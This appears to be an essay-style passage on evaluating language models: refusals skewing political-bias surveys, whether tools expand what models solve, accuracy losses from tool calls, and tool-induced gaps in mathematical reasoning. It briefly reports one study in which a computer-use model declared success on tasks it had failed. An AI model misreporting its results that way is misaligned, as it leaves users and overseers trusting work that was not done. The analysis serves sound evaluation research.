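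Changing the prompt can change $r$, and with it which answers the average describes. Bose (2026) found this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* while repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. In one, the minimal-group experiment, people divide points between their own group and another that differs only in something trivial, such as whether its members prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. People usually favour their own group. Bose ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with either no persona or one sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative or as sceptical and independent-minded.

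The table shows the version in which the prompt named the experiment. Favouritism is the difference between the two groups' points, divided by the total. Bose gives a single range for the first two rows. The last column applies the formula above, on the assumption that each refused allocation could have given everything to either group.

| Persona | Refused | Favouritism in the remaining answers | Possible favouritism overall |
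|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.22 to 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.43 |
| Warm, cooperative | 2.5% | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| Sceptical, independent-minded | 1.9% | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Because of the refusals without a persona, it is unclear whether the model would have favoured its own group at all. The sceptical persona appears to reduce favouritism compared with no persona, but the difference could come entirely from which allocations the model refused. The difference between the two personas is more reliable because the model rarely refused under either. Even so, it comes from one model and two sentences, and Bose cautions that the model may simply have followed the wording of the personas. It is also unclear why the personas reduced refusals. Bose suggests testing a name with no personality attached.

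Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software identified them by phrases with straight apostrophes. The model wrote curly apostrophes, so the software at first counted its refusals as unreadable output.

The same problem affects political surveys. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, some prompts described the user as liberal, conservative or neutral. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 25.5% of the questions from conservative users, 16.2% from liberal ones and 11.9% from neutral ones. On abortion it refused 72% overall. Its answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.62 points on the five-point scale, or 0.58 on the questions it answered for both. Using only those questions removes the imbalance, but how Haiku would have answered the rest remains unknown. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, the difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15.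 GPT-6 Luna answered almost every question, so its range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

These figures include answers obtained by repeating a refused prompt up to five times. Repetition reduces missing data but over-represents untypical replies. If a model answers a question only one time in ten, six attempts will produce an answer 47% of the time, and the data will then include an opinion on a question the model usually refuses to answer. The refusal rate should therefore come from the first attempt, as it does in the paper.

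Refusals can remove a whole model from the results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, but excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the voting results because it refused 98% of the questions in the main condition. The remaining results describe models that were willing to vote. The study also counted replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so a "refusal" in such data may be a balanced discussion.

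### A safer procedure

An evaluator should first ask each question without demanding a choice, and count how often the model picks an option, discusses the issue or declines. The evaluator should then ask the forced version in several wordings. If the answers are read from first-token probabilities, the evaluator should also report the total probability of the valid options before rescaling. In the invented example above, that total was 10%, and readers who saw it would have known not to rely on the 60% alone.

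The options need reordering and relabelling as well. Debevc and colleagues used four versions: the original, one with the order of the answers reversed, one with the labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 on the social scale in the original order and look clearly authoritarian, but its average score over the four versions would be zero.

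Reordering the answer options does not correct for a model that agrees with everything, because "agree" means the same wherever it appears in the list. The evaluator can detect this tendency by pairing each statement with its opposite, such as "the rich pay too much tax" and "the rich pay too little tax".

A score near the centre could come from moderate views or from answers that cancel out, so it needs a further check. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model Debevc and colleagues tested, scored near the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic propositions. Half of its answers pointed left and half right, as they would if it had ignored the content. By comparison, 71% of Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed left.

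Finally, the evaluator should check whether the model's free text supports the option it chose. When the models in the study by Debevc and colleagues wrote an answer before choosing, the option matched the stance in the text in 95.0% of the cases where both were clear, though only 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B. Most models can therefore convert their own text into an option, but they might choose a different one without writing first, so the free text should come from a separate request that does not mention the options. Whoever scores the text should not know which option the model chose.

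The forced answers, the free-text stance and the first-attempt refusal rate should appear side by side for each topic. Scoring refusals as the neutral midpoint would make a model that declines to answer look moderate.

### Whether a forced choice can reveal a hidden leaning

Some researchers see forcing a model to choose as an advantage. Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) described it as giving the model freedom to show its inherent biases. Post-training may teach a model to say that it has no opinions without removing a political slant that still affects its summaries or advice. In that case, a forced choice might expose a slant that a cautious answer would hide.

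Some evidence supports this view. The larger models tested by Debevc and colleagues leaned left and libertarian even after averaging over 300 combinations of language, wording and layout, which a preference for certain labels or positions cannot explain. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by arguing that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires, as Rozado found in 2024, but concedes that the test does not capture open-ended reasoning. However, if those questionnaires all make the model choose from a list, they may share the same distortions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

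Forced answers would be more convincing evidence of a model's opinions if they predicted what it does in other tasks. Barmettler's referendums are a partial test of this. On a Swiss election questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, as in earlier research. On the referendums, most models agreed more with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

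With only eight models, that result cannot rule out a real connection. The models also had to answer each referendum question in one word, which introduced other distortions. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, at about the same rate whether a yes vote would have been progressive or conservative.

A better test would be to measure a model's political leaning with forced choices, then have it summarise articles or draft letters on the same topics without asking for its opinion. Raters who did not know the forced answers would score the slant of each text. If models that leaned further left in the questionnaire also wrote more left-leaning summaries, the forced choices would have revealed a leaning that was hidden by the models' disclaimers.

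## Whether a tool adds capability

A tool puts something into the context that the model did not write, such as the result of a calculation, whereas a mask or a list of options restricts what the model can write. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) offers a proof that tools let a system solve more problems. But in *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91% to 77% when it was given a calculator.

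### The tool loop

In one of those problems, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The prompt describes a tool named `calculate`, which the model calls with an expression such as `48 + 48/2`. The surrounding software evaluates the expression and adds the result, 72, to the context. The model then makes another call or answers.

A calculator evaluates the expression, but the model still has to decide whether to call it, write the right expression and use the result properly. If the model misreads the question and writes `48 + 48*2`, the calculator will correctly return 144, but the answer to the question will be wrong. Models also make calls they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time, and open-source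 models did so 37.5% of the time.

### Counting success over many attempts

Suppose one homework helper always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 30%, but the second can reach problems that the first cannot. To tell them apart, evaluators use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

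$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With ten attempts per problem, the first helper still scores 30%, but the second scores 97%.

An evaluator doesn't know $p$, so they make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contains at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four attempts is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

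Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, note that a rise in ordinary accuracy from 30% to 60% could mean that a system solves new problems or solves the same ones more reliably. Allowing many attempts (a large $k$) helps to separate these cases because reliability then matters less. Zhai and colleagues also vary the number of tool calls allowed in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, a system may have to search for the director first and then search again using that name. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help it look up the answer.

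A system with a high pass@k may still not be useful, since the user may be unable to tell which attempt is right. Correct guesses also raise pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Repeated failures don't prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail 64 times in a row 27% of the time.

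### The proof that tools expand the set of solutions

Wu and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for correct answers, can only change the probabilities of solutions that a text-only model could already produce. Lin and Xu start from this result and argue that a tool removes the limit.

They define a trajectory $y$ as everything in an attempt, including any results from tools. Nearly every trajectory has some tiny probability, so they count only those that reach a threshold $\varepsilon$. For a prompt $x$, this gives the *empirical support* of a system with distribution $p$:

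$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{y : p(y\mid x)\ge\varepsilon\}$$

Their theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the same model's empirical support with a tool. To prove this, they have to show that the model with the tool keeps every output in the text-only model's support and adds at least one more.

They argue that a model loses nothing by gaining a tool, because it can always choose not to use the tool and so can still write any solution the text-only model could.

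To show that something is added, they imagine a function $H$ that assigns a random string of $m$ bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. The tool can compute $H(x)$, but a model without the tool can only guess it, and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. If $y^*$ is a correct solution that contains $H(x)$, then

$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x)=p_{\text{tool}}(y^*\mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

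Suppose the system with the tool produces $y^*$ half the time and $m$ is 20. The text-only model then produces it about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between these two probabilities includes $y^*$ for the system with the tool and excludes it for the text-only model. This part of the proof is sound, and it also covers document search, which can return facts that a model would otherwise have to guess.

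The answer to a maths problem, however, usually follows from the question, so a model could in principle work it out in text. Lin and Xu have a separate argument for such cases, based on the number of tokens available. As with testing a 300-digit number for primality, the working in text grows with the problem, while the program stays about the same length. For any token limit, there is a problem large enough that the text version no longer fits but the program does. (Lin and Xu's theorem puts this the other way round, with one problem size that exceeds every limit, but their proof chooses the size after the limit.)

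This argument is about two ways of carrying out the same procedure, so it does not rule out a different, shorter procedure. Adding the first ten million whole numbers one at a time would not fit in a reply, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the total in one line.

### What Lin and Xu measured

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter through reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems. They compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B working in text, with up to 256 attempts per problem. They tested both on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems, and on two years of the AIME.

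| Attempts | AIME 2024, tool / text | AIME 2025, tool / text | Omni-MATH-512, tool / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 68.4% / 51.8% | 51.3% / 35.9% |
| 16 | 90.2% / 83.1% | 91.2% / 76.1% | 72.3% / 55.7% |
| 256 | 96.7% / 90.0% | 96.7% / 86.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two problems in one year and three in the other. The results on Omni-MATH-512 are more convincing. The model with the tool led by 15 points with one attempt and still led by 14 with 256, and the text-only model needed 256 attempts to match the tool-using model's score with eight. If the tool had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the gap should have narrowed much more.

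In one problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It used geometry to turn this into an equation, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940 that worked. Testing every pair in text would probably not have fitted within the experiment's limit of 16,384 tokens per reply.

However, the compared models differ in training as well as tool access. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model, but their pass@k comparison uses the untrained one. In earlier work they cite, Yue and colleagues found that text-only reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy without improving pass@k at large $k$. If that holds here, training alone would not explain the gap.

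Zhai and colleagues found that the type of training can affect which problems a system solves even when the tool stays the same. They gave a small model a search tool and 64 attempts at each of 100 two-step questions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had not solved before and no longer solved one that it had. When it was trained instead on worked examples for the same practice questions, it solved three new questions and no longer solved seven. These counts are too small to establish either effect separately. But of the ten questions that only one of the two trained models solved, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine, which is unlikely to be chance.

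The effect of training is hardest to exclude for abstract problems. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited computation. Even on the least suitable problems, the system with the tool led by about nine points at 256 attempts. They attribute this to subtler uses of code, such as testing a conjecture on examples before trying to prove it. That may be right, but the comparison leaves out the trained text-only model, so we cannot tell how much of the lead comes from the tool.

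### Where the proof falls short

The theorem is about solutions with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The argument that a model can ignore its tool shows only that text solutions keep a probability above zero, which is much weaker. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of appearing unless the decoder cuts off improbable tokens. This is true even of a model that a tool has made useless.

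A model that can ignore its tool may not do so often enough to keep its success rate above the threshold. Suppose a text-only model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the threshold is 5%. Given a tool, the model calls it in 90% of attempts, all of which fail, and works as before in the other 10%. Its success rate falls to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, which is above zero but below the threshold. The chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts falls from 89% to 18%.

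Adding a tool may change a model's behaviour even if the model never calls it. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on computer tasks, which it could do by clicking on the screen or by calling text-based tools. For the media player VLC, tools could have helped with 16 of the 17 tasks, but neither version ever called one. Adding the tools still raised one version's success rate from 24.7% to 40.0% and lowered the other's from 27.1% to 16.5%. With only 17 tasks, much of this may be chance, but the tool descriptions in the prompt may also have had an effect. Zhai and colleagues state that allowing more rounds of tool use can never lower pass@k, because a system can leave the extra rounds unused. Like Lin and Xu, they assume that an unused option does not affect the system's behaviour.

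Training with a tool can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reports on a tool-training method that produced a model that never called its tool. On three tests, this model's single-attempt accuracy was within about two points of that of a model trained on text alone, but its pass@8 was 4 to 8 points lower.

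In Lin and Xu's own experiment, the system with the tool solved about 79 Omni-MATH problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about nine (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Some problems in both groups may have been solved by luck in 256 attempts. The gains were still far larger than the losses, so the tool helped here, even though the proof does not guarantee it.

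A developer can guarantee that a system with a tool solves at least as much in $2k$ attempts as the text-only model does in $k$ by making half of the system's attempts without the tool and without its description in the prompt.

### Four steps from plain reasoning to a working tool

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of tool use one at a time to find out why a calculator made GPT-4.1-mini worse. They took 500 school maths problems from GSM8K and made four more versions of each by inserting distractors, such as "Marcus sold clips to a different group of customers last summer." The models attempted all five versions under four conditions. In the first they reasoned in text, and in the second the prompt used the style of a function call but offered no tool. The third added a no-op tool as a control, and the fourth replaced it with a working calculator.

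| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Function-call style, no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| No-op tool | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Working calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

The differences between successive rows add up to the total effect. For GPT-4.1-mini,

$$\underbrace{-3.96}_{\text{style}}\;\underbrace{-\,37.92}_{\text{calling a tool}}\;\underbrace{+\,27.76}_{\text{real results}}=-14.12$$

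Zhang and colleagues conclude that the calculator helped, but not enough to offset the harm done by the tool-calling procedure. They call this harm the tool-use tax.

The sum is correct, but the two large terms depend on how the no-op tool affects the model. The prompt for the tool conditions told the model to call the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. A model that followed these instructions and got nothing back had no permitted way to find the answer. Much of the 38-point loss may therefore come from the empty result rather than from making the call. In that case, much of the 28-point gain from the working calculator only reverses a loss that only the control caused. A fairer control would be a no-op tool that returned a message saying it was unavailable and telling the model to work without it.

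Comparing the function-call style directly with the working calculator, without the no-op row, avoids the problem. In this comparison, the loss is 10.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 32.8 for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's total loss of 15.6 points therefore came from the prompt style, before it had any tool.

The prompts also differed in whether the working came before the answer, which may have affected the results. For plain reasoning, the model had to write its working first. In the tool conditions, the final reply had an answer field followed by a brief explanation field, so any working in the explanation came too late to help. Another experiment supports the idea that the models lacked room to reason. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when the model should check its work and call the calculator again. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out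 problems from 50.6% to 69.1%. When the model also had to reason in words before the next call, accuracy reached 74.9%, compared with 82.6% for plain reasoning.

The loss in accuracy from using the calculator was just as large without distractors, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a weakness that distractors bring out. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, a gap of 17.8 points. All three models had a larger gap on the original problems than on average over the five versions.

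The gap nearly disappeared on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The tools could search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.06% with plain reasoning, 85.66% with the function-call style, 84.87% with no-op tools and 86.44% with working tools, which is 0.62 points below plain reasoning. The passages were in the context in all four conditions, so the model could find the answer there even if a tool returned nothing. This suggests that making a call does little harm when the model can get the information another way.

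### How many of the gains are new

A tool may get credit for problems that the model could have solved without it. Zhang and colleagues measure this with *capability overlap*. They take the problems that a model solves with the working tool but not with the no-op tool, and calculate the share it also solves by plain reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini, the overlap was 744 of 780 (95.4%) on the maths problems and 32 of 57 (56.1%) on HotpotQA.

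Despite the different percentages, the working tool gained a similar share of problems that plain reasoning had missed on both tests. There were 36 of these among 2,500 problems in maths and 25 among 1,785 on HotpotQA, or 1.4% of each test. The overlap was higher in maths mainly because the no-op tool lowered accuracy much more there, which left many more ordinary problems for the working tool to "gain". Plain reasoning solved 91% of the maths problems, so an overlap of 95% is close to what a random selection of problems would give.

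In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask how many of an agent's successes are also possible without tools, instead of using the no-op tool. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, the text-only model compared with DeepEyesV2 correctly named the material of a glove on its first try, while an agent ran code that only displayed the same picture again.

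Guo and colleagues ran DeepEyesV2 and Thyme normally and then with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a text-only model on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with all tool use removed. Across 15 tests, 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives, the same agent without code or the text-only model. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Compared with its run without tools, DeepEyesV2 turned a wrong answer into a right one on 9.3% of the problems where it called a tool, and a right answer into a wrong one on 9.4%.

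The share of DeepEyesV2's successes that required tools varied widely between tests, from 0.7% on reading text in images to 17.7% on visual logic puzzles, 18.5% on detailed visual reasoning and 25.7% on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams. Even these figures do not establish that the tools were necessary. On MathVision, DeepEyesV2 scored 28.4% with tools and 28.5% without, yet it missed about 43% of the problems it solved with tools when it had to work without them. It must therefore have solved a similar number of other problems only without tools. Either tools help with some problems and hurt with others, or the agent's answers to hard problems vary a great deal between runs. Guo and colleagues report that total scores changed by at most 1.3 points when they repeated the tests, but they do not report how many individual answers changed, so it is unclear which explanation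 is right.

They also kept the agents' tool calls but replaced the results with an empty placeholder. Scores fell by no more than 4.2 points on any of the 15 tests, compared with the 38-point drop for GPT-4.1-mini in maths. The agents could still see the image, just as the models in the HotpotQA experiment could still read the passages.

### A task that depends on running the program

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a task with the opposite result. A hidden rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single bit. The rule consists of many terms, each of which equals 1 only if certain bits in the row are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new rows with their outputs, and has to find the next term. It needs to work out what the known terms contribute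 to each output, remove that contribution, and find which three of 12 bits explain the rest. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess succeeds 0.45% of the time.

The prompt contains all the necessary information, and a short program can find the answer. But about 128 of the 255 known terms can affect each row, and a single error reverses the result. A model that evaluated 99% of the terms correctly would get the right total for only about 54% of the rows, compared with 50% for guessing.

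| Known terms | Sol 5.6, text only | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, text only | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Sol 5.6 is an OpenAI model and Opus 4.8 is an Anthropic one. Server errors stopped four of Sol's runs with code before they finished, and Sol would still be at 88% if those runs were counted as failures.

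Koplow and colleagues tested whether writing a program helps a model even when nothing runs it, by making the model plan more carefully. They used two smaller models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Thinking. After a model had used code to find a term at depth 31, they left the successful program and its output in the context, told the model that it could no longer run code, and asked for the next term. The models had one attempt and three chances to revise it. Accuracy never exceeded 0.4%, which is no better than guessing. Both models were also near chance at this depth without tools, so having a correct program in the context made no measurable difference when they couldn't run it.

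### Which tasks and models gain

These results differ partly because the tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. GPT-4.1-mini already solved 91% of the school maths problems, so a perfect calculator could have added at most nine points, and disrupting the model's reasoning could easily lose more than that. In the hidden-rule task, the models without code were almost always wrong. The type of tool also matters, because a calculator evaluates an expression that the model has already worked out, while an interpreter can search through thousands of possibilities. Model size alone cannot explain the contrast, since Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters lost 33 points with the calculator in one experiment and rose from near chance to high accuracy with the interpreter in the other.

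Whether tools help also depends on the model. Fan and colleagues gave identical tools to a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before acting and one that does not. Over 309 computer tasks and five runs, the reasoning version's success rate rose from 30.5% to 34.5% with the tools, while the other's fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. The version without reasoning sometimes invented tool names, and on 33.0% of tasks it declared success when it had failed, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning version. They describe the link between reasoning and these results as an association, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

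A model can use tools more often without becoming more accurate. When Fan and colleagues rewarded a model for calling its spreadsheet tools, its rate of tool use rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve. Lin and Xu instead rewarded their model for correct answers, so training favoured using code when it helped.

Recent models can gain a lot from tools on suitable problems. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested several models on 329 combinatorial problems, which require finding an arrangement that satisfies a list of conditions or showing that none exists. With Python, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51.7% to 72.9%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet gained most partly because it had reasoned less than the others without the tool, and the paper concludes that tools and longer reasoning can partly replace each other. A large gain in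 single-attempt accuracy may therefore occur because the model stopped reasoning too soon without the tool. To find out whether Python let Sonnet solve problems it otherwise couldn't, one would have to give it a generous token limit and many attempts without the tool, and count the problems it still never solved.

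## How tool access changes the reasoning behind correct answers

A tool can change how a model reaches an answer even when the answer stays the same, and a count of correct answers cannot reveal this. One problem that Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When to Trust Tools?* asks for the smallest distance $d$ between the origin and the curve $y = x^2/2 - 9$. The square of the distance is

$$d^2 = x^2 + \left(\frac{x^2}{2}-9\right)^2 = \frac{(x^2-16)^2}{4} + 17$$

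The first term on the right is never negative, so the smallest value of $d^2$ is 17, at $x = 4$ and $x = -4$. A program that calculates $d^2$ at thousands of points will also find 17, but it rules out a smaller value only at those points, not on the whole curve as the algebra does. If the problem asks for a derivation, the program's solution is incomplete, although a grader who checks only the number will mark both solutions as correct.

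*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this failure *tool-induced myopia*, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In the paper's main example, a model derived a minimum step by step without a tool, but searched for it numerically when given a code interpreter. Using code for an exact calculation within a full derivation does not count as myopia.

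### Seven models with and without an interpreter

To study this, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues needed problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. They had GPT-5 sort competition problems by these two criteria and kept 1,679, most of them from Omni-MATH. They used 1,000 for evaluation and the rest to develop a remedy. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 problems, both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's "helpful but not sufficient" labels. Code alone may therefore be a legitimate way to solve some of the benchmark problems.

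Seven models attempted the problems with and without an interpreter. The researchers measured accuracy and, only for problems with correct final answers, assessed the reasoning in three ways. GPT-5 compared the two solutions to each problem, in random order, and chose the one with fewer errors. It also calculated the share of steps in a reference solution that were missing from the model's solution. A process reward model, a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps, judged whether the steps in each solution were correct.

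In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the interpreter and the second is with it. The last column gives the share of comparisons won by the solution written with the interpreter.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Missing steps (%) | Step-checker score | Won with interpreter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 93.0 / 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 88.6 / 85.9 | 45.6 |
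| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 73.6 / 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 57.5 / 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 65.0 / 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 81.5 / 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 77.9 / 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 76.7 / 71.1 | 47.6 |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy but worsened all three measures of reasoning. The most consistent change was in missing steps, which rose for every model, but the increase was small. In a reference solution with 20 steps, 2.6 percentage points is about half a step.

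The pairwise comparisons are less consistent. They were practically a tie for o4-mini, and for Claude Opus 4 the solutions written with the interpreter won clearly. The margin was as large as the one against the interpreter for GPT-4.1-mini, which was the strongest evidence of harm in these comparisons. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini also gained far more accuracy than the other models, so the interpreter may have helped them find better solutions as well as more correct answers.

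Some of the rise in missing steps may come from a change in which problems were counted. If Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored each version on everything it got right, o4-mini's results with the interpreter include at least 193 problems it failed without the tool, and those are probably harder. If o4-mini missed as many steps as before on the problems it already got right, missing 52.5% on the new ones would explain the whole rise. This can't explain the whole rise for GPT-5, which gained only 44 problems and would have had to miss more than 100% of their steps.

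### From arithmetic slips to gaps in the argument

GPT-5 also labelled the types of error in each solution. With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic errors became less common, as one would expect when a program does the calculations. But logical errors, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

A solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how a correct calculation can leave such a gap. The model had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It worked through a few cases algebraically, then ran a script that found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

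They are, but the script had only tried starting numbers up to some limit. Call the starting number $n$. The largest possible product of a pair is $(n+4)(n+5)$, and the smallest possible sum of the other two products is $n(n+3)+(n+1)(n+2)$. A solution therefore requires

$$2n^2+6n+2 \le n^2+9n+20, \quad\text{or}\quad (n-6)(n+3)\le 0$$

so $n$ cannot exceed 6. With this one line added, the same search would have been a complete proof. The fault was not in using a search but in assuming, without an argument, that it had covered every case.

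### More calls and harder problems

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of tool calls: up to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. In most models, solutions with more calls missed more steps, scored lower with the step checker, and lost more often to the solution written without a tool. The researchers conclude that heavier reliance on the tool makes the reasoning worse.

Harder problems could produce much of the same pattern, because they take more calls and their solutions have more steps to leave out. The pairwise comparison partly controls for this, since both solutions address the same problem, but a hard problem may also widen the gap between them. The study found no reliable link between longer or more complicated code and missing steps, but difficulty could still explain the pattern because a hard problem can need many short programs. A better test would limit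 the number of calls at random and compare solutions to the same problem under different limits.

GPT-5 used the interpreter on 73.7% of the problems, so its results with tool access include many solutions written without running code. Access to the tool may still have affected these solutions, as the uncalled tools may have in the VLC tasks. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that an unnecessary tool cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of answering simple questions from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Evaluators should therefore report solutions with no calls separately from those with one to three.

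### How far to trust the measures

The model judge is probably the most reliable of the three measures of reasoning. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad-level problems and tested how well models could reproduce the labels. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps) of 86.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

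However, a model judge may require more detail than a human would. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model marked students down for skipping steps that their course did not require. Such a judge would penalise a short solution whether or not the solver had relied on a program. GPT-5 was also instructed to break ties in favour of clearer reasoning, which could bias it towards style.

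The count of missing steps depends on the reference solution. A model that uses a different valid method will appear to have skipped steps, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge. Even without tools, the models "missed" 46.2% of the steps in problems they had solved, so many of these missing steps must reflect different methods or briefer writing. A tool that leads a model to choose another valid method would raise the figure without making the reasoning worse.

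The step checker is the weakest measure. Without tools, it gave GPT-4.1-mini the highest score and GPT-5 the lowest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. A closely related checker reached only 57.6% balanced accuracy in Pandit and colleagues' test. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that such checkers accumulate errors over long solutions and often fail to credit a solution that corrects its own mistake. For example, if a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a flawless ten-step solution passes 82% of the time, but a flawless forty-step solution passes only 45% of the time. Long solutions with many tool calls would score worse even if every step were sound.

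The measures can disagree badly, as they did for Claude Opus 4. Its step-checker score fell by 20 points with the interpreter, yet GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the interpreter. That 20-point drop accounts for half of the average fall across the seven models.

Two of the researchers therefore read some of the solutions themselves. For each model, they chose the ten solutions with the most missing steps from those that had correct answers, had lost the pairwise comparison and had been faulted by the step checker. They found myopia in 54.3% of the solutions they read. The failure is evidently real, but the measures wrongly flagged almost half of these solutions, which had looked like the worst cases. Since the researchers read no ordinary solutions, the audit does not show how common the failure is overall.

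One of these solutions concerned a king on a 7 × 7 board that starts in a corner and cannot move within a column. The model, o4-mini, correctly answered that the king can visit at most 43 cells without repeating one. But it referred to a counting argument for the upper limit without giving it, and suggested a computer search to find a path that long. The missing argument is short. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 cells, so the king can visit at most 22 cells in the odd ones, for a total of 43.

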